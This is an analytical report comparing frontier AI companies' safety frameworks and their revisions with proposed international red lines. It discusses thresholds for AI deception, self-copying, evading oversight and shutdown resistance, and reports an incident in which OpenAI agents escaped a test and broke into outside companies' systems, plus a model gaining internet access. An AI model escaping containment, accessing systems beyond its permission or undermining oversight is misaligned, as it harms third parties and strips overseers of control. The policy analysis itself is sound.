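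The companies and the campaigners are fairly close on cyberattacks. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests prohibiting the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Its examples include attacks on well-defended targets that an AI carries out from start to finish, and the discovery of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Controlled release, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta offer, would presumably remain legal. The dispute would be over who decides that a release is controlled. A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the company's lower cyber threshold vague and worries that it depends on "automating" attacks, because AI could greatly strengthen human hackers well before it automates their work.

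Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although its models reached outsiders' systems in four tests. The company says its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that it leaves other harms to its usage rules and other research. Those priorities may be defensible, but they mean that one of the two developers whose chiefs addressed the Security Council has no threshold for a danger that appears on both lists.

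Company thresholds and the proposed red lines describe self-improvement in similar words, but the thresholds depend on how much AI contributes to research, whereas the red lines depend on whether AI has permission to improve itself. Anthropic's threshold is crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI automation doubles the rate of AI progress. By Anthropic's reckoning, if the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would make it grow 81-fold. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI development and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team that is improving AI.

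A laboratory whose directors let AI run all its research could cross the companies' research thresholds without crossing the Global Call's red line, which requires only that humans authorise the improvement. It might still cross the Beijing red line, which also requires human assistance. A much weaker model that secretly copied itself to an outside server would cross a red line on both lists while remaining far below either company's research thresholds.

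Companies set almost no thresholds for unauthorised copying. Anthropic had one until October 2024, when it turned it into a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI lists replication as a "research category", and these categories have no thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists the others as concealing capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that these are areas where OpenAI thinks it does not yet understand the danger well enough or lacks good tests.

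Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a threshold for deception. Its tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness" applies to a model that can work out the circumstances it is running in and get around basic oversight, so that the company can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. When a model reaches that level, the company periodically assesses the risk, including from its own internal use of the model, and adds extra monitoring if it finds the risk unacceptable. Anthropic has a comparable threshold for systems with access to sensitive assets and some capacity for "subterfuge". Its main response is to publish risk reports that describe the danger and the company's monitoring.

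Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced loss of control as a third area of concern and reported that Muse Spark, the model Meta released in April, lacked the autonomy to pose that risk. Meta also plans to publish a description of how each model should behave, including being honest, accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and then to report how well the model follows it. Nothing else from the four companies comes as close to the proposed red lines on shutdown and power-seeking, but Meta has not said it will withhold a model that falls short.

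Mass manipulation is one of the Global Call's examples outside the table. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. A year later, harmful manipulation was back, along with loss of control, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which OpenAI published to show how its practices meet Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI thus restored the risk in a document written for regulators, after dropping it when it was free to choose.

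### Why the overlap is partial

Capability tests would not detect most of the uses on the Global Call's list. A government can build a mass surveillance system from ordinary software for recognising faces and matching records. Chatbots already write well enough to pass for people, so a rule against impersonation has to require disclosure regardless of the model's capabilities. A state could hand nuclear launch decisions to a very simple program, and its simplicity would add to the danger. Companies can restrict such uses in their contracts and usage policies, but the uses do not fit naturally in a document built around dangerous capabilities. Another reason for their omission is that armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the most likely customers for several of these uses.

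States have done a little better than the companies on nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring. The United States and China have a one-sentence agreement on nuclear weapons, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. The recommendation is not binding, but the European Union bans some uses outright. On AI self-improvement, three companies have set thresholds, while states have reached no agreement.

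The proposed red lines are in part closer to company thresholds than the usual contrast between behaviours and capabilities suggests. Three of the five Beijing lines forbid an *ability*: a system must not be able to copy itself, attack computers on its own or consistently deceive its overseers. A company could test for all three. These lines differ from company thresholds in what follows the test. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its Astra model, which set off a search for adequate safeguards. Under the Beijing statement, the company's inability to rule them out would have counted against the model, as the inconclusive weapons tests of 2025 would have done.

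Under its own rules, Google DeepMind may still release a model that has reached a critical level for misuse if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It considers, among other things, whether rival models already on the market are just as capable and less protected, in which case the release would add little danger. This is reasonable for one company acting alone, but if every company reasoned this way, one careless release would make the next easier to justify, and standards would fall without any company breaking its rules. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards help society only if all relevant organisations adopt them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

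Unlike the red lines, however, the thresholds come with tests, which is a large advantage. Google DeepMind runs what it calls early warning evaluations, and sets alert levels meant to go off before a model reaches the critical level. Meta usually tests a version of each model without its safeguards, and has senior staff assign the model a risk level that determines which protections it needs. Meta also promises to publish how its models compare with human experts, where the comparison is relevant.

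The Beijing statement has no tests for its red lines. It does not specify how much added influence is undue, or how much help with weapons design is substantial. The scientists knew this and asked for methods to make the red lines testable before systems came near them. Much of that work has since taken place inside the companies.

Company thresholds can be vague too. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated research twice since February 2026 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind calls its manipulation threshold exploratory. For new dangers, such as systems that resist control, both the campaigners and the companies are guessing at the wording. States have an advantage with chemical weapons, an older danger, because they already have an inspectorate. In March 2026, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a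 list of ways AI might be misused in its field.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold limits the expected harm from a model, meaning the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. The same model can exceed a capability threshold while staying within a risk threshold, or the reverse.

Suppose that, without AI, the chance of a terrorist attack with an engineered disease is 1 in 10,000 each year, and that such an attack would kill 100,000 people on average. The expected toll is then 10 deaths a year. A new model that can coach novices raises the chance to 5 in 10,000 if anyone may use it freely. The model has added 4 in 10,000:

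added expected deaths = 0.0004 × 100,000 = 40 a year

Now suppose that safeguards remove 95% of the added danger. Two expected deaths a year remain.

A company with a capability threshold checks whether the model can coach novices. The model can do so with or without safeguards, because they block the ability without removing it. The company has to act, but it can't tell from the threshold alone whether the safeguards are enough. A company with a risk threshold of 10 added deaths a year would refuse to release the model without safeguards, which would add 40 deaths a year, and would release the model with safeguards, which would add 2.

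A less capable model can even be more dangerous than a stronger one. Suppose a weaker model adds only 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an attack. It falls below the company's capability threshold, so the company releases it with ordinary protections, which in this example do nothing to stop such misuse. It adds 10 expected deaths a year, five times as many as the stronger model does with its safeguards.

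The advantage of risk thresholds here depends on figures that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If the attack would kill a million people instead of 100,000, the protected model adds 20 deaths a year and should stay off the market. If the safeguards remove 70% of the danger instead of 95%, it adds 12 deaths a year, which is also too many. Whether the model can coach novices does not depend on these figures.

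In practice the frameworks mix risk and capability thresholds. Google DeepMind defines its critical capability level for weapons in terms of risk, as help that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and then identifies the abilities each scenario requires. Anthropic gives a severity for new biological weapons, consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, but no probability. None of the three puts a number on acceptable risk.

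The process therefore starts with a fairly testable question about capability and ends with an unquantified judgement about risk. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The final judgement determines whether the public gets the model, and it is the part of the process that outsiders are least able to check.

Prohibitions leave less room for this kind of calculation. An estimate that safeguards stop 95% of the danger would probably not meet the Beijing statement's standard of proof, so a prohibition would sometimes block a model whose expected harm was small. Supporters of prohibitions can answer that expected deaths are a poor guide when the worst case is a pandemic and the probabilities are guesses, and that a strict line at least stays the same when a company revises its estimate.

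### What the campaigners make of company promises

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes that red lines "build upon and enforce" companies' commitments, and says that companies' frameworks have already begun to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice. It cites OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security. It also cites the Seoul commitments as proof that the industry accepts the need for red lines, and proposes turning those voluntary pledges into shared thresholds that governments could write into regulation and public procurement.

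Equating company thresholds with red lines is generous to the companies and not quite consistent. A red line marks something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but most of the frameworks let a company sell such a model once it is satisfied with its safeguards. Companies can also weaken their commitments to stop. Meta's earlier *Frontier AI Framework* said that if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The corresponding sentence in the 2026 version says Meta will carry out the measures listed in a table, and no longer mentions stopping. The revision also widened the threshold from models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to those that would "substantially contribute" to one, so it wasn't simply a retreat.

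The main weakness, which the organisers recognise, is that companies define critical capabilities differently. The organisers write that these definitions need to be harmonised and strengthened. To enforce them, they suggest three measures, each of which would take a decision away from the company that wrote the threshold: a treaty, national regulators able to license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance.

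### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on red lines and have them working by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. The United States, where three of the four companies and the owner of the fourth are based, has rejected any global regulator. Even governments that wanted a treaty would have struggled to negotiate, ratify and staff one in fifteen months.

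The organisers had also hoped for smaller steps. They wanted states to endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the declaration there contained none. By December they wanted either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch talks on a treaty. The September call by twenty countries and the European Union to keep AI under human control comes closest to such a joint statement, but it only expresses a shared purpose and is a long way from a text that negotiators could amend. France has made AI safety a priority of its presidency of the G7, a group of large democracies, and could still act through it until 31 December.

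The campaign has had more success among experts. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months, and report that the same six dangers came up at each: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. One workshop, with 76 experts from 16 countries, led to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). Agreement among people who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines is weak evidence of what governments would sign. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* records that Xi Jinping called in 2026 for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and for measures to prevent loss of control, which is slightly stronger evidence. MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for limits on AI, so it has an interest in interpreting such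 remarks optimistically.

Campaigners point to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which middle-ranking countries and civil society achieved without the largest military powers. The precedent is weaker for AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out the developers of nearly all the most capable models. The mine ban did some good from the start because each country that joined gave up its own landmines. Countries that joined an AI treaty could still bargain with access to their markets. The Beijing scientists' plan to tie market access to common rules would give a company in California a reason to obey a treaty its own government had refused to sign.

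## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

Anthropic published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. It is the oldest of the company frameworks, and Anthropic has revised it eight times, including five times between February and July 2026. The company keeps most of the old versions online and gives reasons for its changes, which makes the policy a good test of the objection that companies can rewrite their own thresholds. Most of the revisions were small and a few made the policy stricter, but one withdrew the promise that most resembled a prohibition.

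### The original pledge and the revisions of 2024 and 2025

The first version sorted dangerous capabilities into AI Safety Levels, named after laboratory biosafety levels, and matched each level with safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee the policy.

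Dario Amodei told the Bletchley summit that Anthropic wrote the policy because AI's risks were hard to measure. According to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, the computation available for AI was then growing eightfold a year. Nobody could predict exactly what models would be able to do in two years, so it was sensible to commit in advance to rules of the form "if a model can do this, we must have that in place."

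The pledge stayed in place through the next three revisions. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. But the rules around the pledge changed considerably, and kept changing after the February 2026 rewrite.

| Version | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
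| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Full assessment at least every three months, using tests specified in advance | Every six months, with staff arguing that the model is far enough from each threshold |
| 2.0 | Level 2 security covers attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers | It no longer does |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | Anthropic defines the tests for the next safety level by the time it builds models at the current one | It reconsiders all its thresholds whenever it moves to stronger safeguards |
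| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Level 3 security excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state has compromised |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | No mention of pausing in other situations | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in them |
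| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust about outside reviewers | The Trust must approve the reviewers, and can ask for a review |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons refers to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Damage comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted risk reports | At least 200 employees do |

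Some of these changes are improvements. A fixed test can miss a new danger, and asking staff to make the case that a model is safe rightly puts the burden of proof on them. Version 3.3 also covers some smaller catastrophes that version 3.0 excluded. But several of the changes removed requirements that Anthropic had found hard to meet.

The clearest example is from October 2024, when the company reviewed its first year under the policy and, in its running log of changes, admitted to four shortfalls (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the tests had not been designed to leave the required safety margin, meant to give warning before a model with six times the effective computing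 power crossed a threshold.

Anthropic judged that none of this had endangered anyone, which is plausible. It then extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the rule about placeholder tests, and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. Only for the weak testing techniques did it improve its compliance work instead of changing the rule. To its credit, Anthropic published the list of breaches itself, but a regulator that found four breaches would not usually let the company responsible rewrite three of the rules.

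Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose every revision, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of the company's directors. The published changelogs include the reasons for each change but not who voted for it or what the Trust advised.

Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy "prior to or on its effective date", so it need not give advance notice. It dates each entry in its log to the day the new version took effect, including the entry for the February 2026 rewrite. Customers, governments and rival developers could read the explanation only once the policy had changed.

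### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic has acted on its thresholds. In May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices with biological weapons, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 measures for the first time.

Anthropic had published its plans for these measures in October 2024. Access controls could, for example, give vetted biologists looser restrictions than the general public. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models trained to spot dangerous material, would check users' prompts and the model's answers as they appeared. Slower monitoring would look for threats afterwards, with a cheap model scanning everything and passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would quickly patch jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards. The plans also included controls on employees' access to the model's weights.

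Every check uses computing power that Anthropic could otherwise sell, and an overly cautious classifier turns away legitimate scientists. The policy gives no figure for the cost. Amodei lists the aggressive filtering of biology questions among the choices that show the company's seriousness, and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that those choices came at substantial cost. His agreement carries some weight because he is a blogger who often criticises Anthropic.

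Anthropic wrote a threshold, prepared for it over several months, and accepted the expense when it could no longer show that its model was below it. No treaty or law on AI and biological weapons required this. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's record for the argument that company thresholds can replace international red lines. Anthropic calls the effect of such a threshold a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline makes a company do difficult work it would otherwise put off.

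The change to the rule on insiders took effect in the same month. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may well be right, but the company lowered a Level 3 requirement just before it would have had to meet it, and the only people who could have refused the change worked for Anthropic or sat on its board.

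The stop condition was not triggered in May 2025 because the safeguards were ready. Anthropic has not publicly faced the harder case, in which a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards do not exist.

### When version 3 requires a pause

Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ little on ordinary chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its Level 3 protections and expects to meet its recommendation.

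The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans is much wider for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers protect such a system against even the best-resourced attackers, which would probably mean the fourth of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute. It also recommends protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Its own plans include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These plans are serious, but a company could carry out all of them and still fall short of the recommended standard.

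The stop condition is in an appendix on competitors, which describes two situations in which Anthropic will delay a model:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has a "highly capable" model or will have one imminently, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
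- *Everyone is careful.* There is "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for their safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The appendix imposes no duty to delay when a rival is close behind and careless, which is the situation that most worries people who fear a race. The duty also lasts only as long as the lead. Anthropic could pause to build safeguards, see a competitor catch up after four months, and resume before finishing them.

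The standard of evidence has changed too. In May 2025, Anthropic treated doubt about a model as a reason to add safeguards. Under the appendix, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies' secret projects, so the duty may not apply when it is unsure what rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in.

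In its July 2026 version, Anthropic uses "highly capable" only for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If a new model could help an expert team create a pandemic and no available safeguard was good enough, the 2025 pledge would have required Anthropic to stop. The appendix would not require this if the model was still well below the research threshold, even if Anthropic were years ahead of everyone else.

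Anthropic would probably stop anyway, and it now says that the appendix does not prevent it from pausing in other cases. Version 3 also has checks that the appendix leaves out. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks, the Trust and the board must both approve the report. Oddly, the Trust can therefore block a single decision that relies heavily on rivals' behaviour, but is only consulted when Anthropic rewrites the rule for all such decisions.

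The new stop condition is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic's promise to stop has no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could reply that it is allowed to define its own thresholds, and that a risk the world faces anyway is more tolerable than one Anthropic adds. Every signatory could give the same reply, and several other companies have their own competitor clauses.

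### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic calls the rewrite a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses the ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

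The argument is sound for misuse, since a terrorist who can't use Claude may be able to use another model. It is weaker for dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model that escapes from a test or sabotages the training of its successor, because a pause at Anthropic does remove the risk from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also gave up its pledge before the pledge had required a pause, writing in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

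Anthropic's other reason is that it wrote the early rules with little evidence. It found that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid, and that it could not say in advance which tests would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. The log supports this. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its lower threshold for automated research, but said that ruling out this possibility was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised.

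Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The company may have found that its tests no longer worked, but the rule also changed as its models were getting close to the threshold. Either or both could explain the change, and the log doesn't show which.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily come away with the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably.

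Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong disputed this. One pointed to an earlier description of such commitments, which said a developer would delay its models "if needed" until the safeguards were ready. The reader thought it would be strange if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

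A third group never believed in the pledge. Before the rewrite, a commenter under *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the commenter did not expect one in practice.

People dispute whether Anthropic broke its word, but its pledge could not have replaced an international red line either way. If the pledge was firm, the company still withdrew it overnight. If Karnofsky is right that it always had an exit, then for more than two years many readers mistook a conditional plan for a prohibition.

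According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses internally. If he is right, regulators can hold Anthropic only to the weaker document, while Anthropic can change the stronger one at will.

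### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new rules. In its filings for a stock market listing, it disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, quotes the filing and compares it with earlier drafts. On 2 November the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the new determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It still considered that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold.

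In February, the threshold was the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Since July, the definition has excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and its reasoning is careful, but a threshold that is still changing a few months before a company reaches it can't give outsiders much warning.

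Outside review worked here, up to a point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it.

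METR could publish its disagreement, which is an improvement over the policy's first years. Anthropic could still remove anything confidential, and what it removed included forecasts for future models. Anthropic now bases its decision that it has reached the threshold partly on those forecasts.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Amodei says that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so Anthropic would struggle to show clear evidence of a significant lead. There is also no strong evidence that every rival is careful. The 2025 version required safeguards at the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and in it Anthropic pledged not to go on without them.

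Anthropic slowed down all the same. Amodei (2026) set out several voluntary steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company delayed pre-training its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

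Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic deserves some credit for pausing when its own rules didn't require it, and defenders of self-regulation can fairly say that the company's judgement worked better here than its written policy. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, and another chief executive, or the same one under pressure from new shareholders, could choose not to delay at all.

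The steps also show that Anthropic does much less alone than it thinks companies should do together. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and to let regulators block the training or release of models without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

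Anthropic is considering another update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Revising a policy and amending a treaty

Treaties can also be revised. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two procedures, one of which covers amendments to the main text. A third of the members must support holding a special conference, where the amendment passes only if a majority of all members vote for it and none vote against. It takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

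Technical changes to the annexes, which include the lists of controlled chemicals, are easier. A change recommended by the treaty body's executive council passes unless a member objects within 90 days, and normally takes effect 180 days after approval. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. In November 2019 the members agreed to add that family of chemicals to the lists, and the change took effect in June 2020.

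That took 27 months, whereas Anthropic produced five versions of its policy in less than five months, and some of them corrected mistakes. A company's speed is an advantage in revising tests and definitions. If states had written the threshold for automated AI research into a treaty in February 2026, they would probably still be bound by a definition that its own drafters had found to be wrong.

Being able to change quickly is much less of an advantage for the promise to stop. People rely on such a promise because it will hold when keeping it becomes difficult, so a quick way out removes most of its value. States can leave treaties too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Much like Anthropic, they reasoned that one side's restraint is dangerous if the other side doesn't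 share it. But the treaty made each of them wait six months after giving formal notice, and the remaining members were still bound.

A company could copy the useful parts of this. It could still tighten any rule immediately, and change its tests immediately if it published the reasons. Before weakening a threshold or a stop condition, it could give 90 days' notice, the period a state must wait before leaving the Chemical Weapons Convention. The old rule could still apply to any model already in training, so nobody could change the standard for a model after seeing its test results.

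Consent is harder, but Anthropic could require the Trust's approval for such a change, as it already does for the choice of outside reviewers. It could also ask a reviewer with METR's level of access to publish an opinion first. Anthropic would then have to justify the change with evidence the reviewer could check, showing that the old rule had failed or that rivals were ahead. Version 3.0 would have met only part of this standard, because Anthropic explained its reasons at length but gave no notice and needed no agreement from anyone outside its governance.

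Even a much better procedure would leave the decision to people chosen by the company or by a trust it created. By contrast, when members of the Chemical Weapons Convention vote on a change, each government represents, however imperfectly, people whom the weapons might kill.

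## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the GPT-6 Astra model

When Anthropic met its threshold for automated research, its policy no longer required it to stop. In August 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model neared the highest level of danger for cyberattacks, OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, still contained a requirement to halt development. OpenAI held back some of the work, tightened its controls, and began releasing Astra 27 days after its first public warning. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how a few words in the framework are interpreted, and only OpenAI was entitled to interpret them.

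### High, Critical and the order to halt

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the first version of the framework, from December 2023, as limiting the deployment or development of models according to their level of risk. The second version, from April 2025, sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could add to existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

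A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find flaws that software makers do not know about and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For Critical models, the framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

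The halt requires only that safeguards be "specified", so OpenAI can end it by writing down what adequate safeguards would be, although the separate rule about development still requires the safeguards to work. Both rules depend on a Critical standard, which the framework doesn't contain. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards only for the High level. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI knew about the gap and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

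### What OpenAI did, and the rule on each date

OpenAI announced no new version of the framework between August and October 2026, so the April 2025 text applied to every step it took.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's step | The framework's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security controls | Extra safeguards during development for a model forecast to reach Critical |
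| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in some training, keeps its largest run on hold, and promises to change the framework | An update expected before any model reaches Critical |
| 28 August | Restarts the largest run | Sufficient safeguards during development, if the model is Critical |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient | A halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards |
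| 3 September | Begins a limited release of Astra | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| 20 September | Pauses training of its most capable models after one gains internet access | A review of any safeguard that is not working as expected |
| Late September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No threshold for deception, but safeguards must withstand it |
| 1 October | Resumes training | Sufficient safeguards during development of a Critical model |

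OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. After a test, the framework lets the company's advisers decide that a model has crossed a threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper tests. "Cannot rule out" falls under the third option, so on a literal reading the order to halt did not yet apply.

OpenAI could have read its framework more cautiously. In 2025, several companies with similar doubts about biological weapons applied the full safeguards for the level they could not rule out. Under that approach, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra on 7 August until it had specified Critical safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it specified them that day, when it published a list of new controls, including isolated test environments, tighter protection of the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

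OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements by 18 August, while "a significant number" of jobs remained paused. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models intended for deployment. Press accounts differ on how much OpenAI paused. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* says OpenAI paused "much of its model development", while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) refers to "some aspects" of training, which is closer to OpenAI's own account.

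OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to a July incident in which its agents escaped from a test and broke into outside companies' systems. Astra was not involved in the incident. The threshold therefore explains the restrictions on Astra from 7 August, but probably not the most widely reported pause.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical and declared that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". By OpenAI's account, then, Astra was never known to be Critical while its safeguards were known to be inadequate, so the order to halt never applied. Four days earlier, the company had restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra.

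The stop condition did not formally bind. In OpenAI's view, its safeguards met the condition, and the company had not changed it, since the September post still linked to the April 2025 framework. The promised update had not arrived, so OpenAI worked out what a Critical model required while it already had one.

### How strictly OpenAI judged Astra

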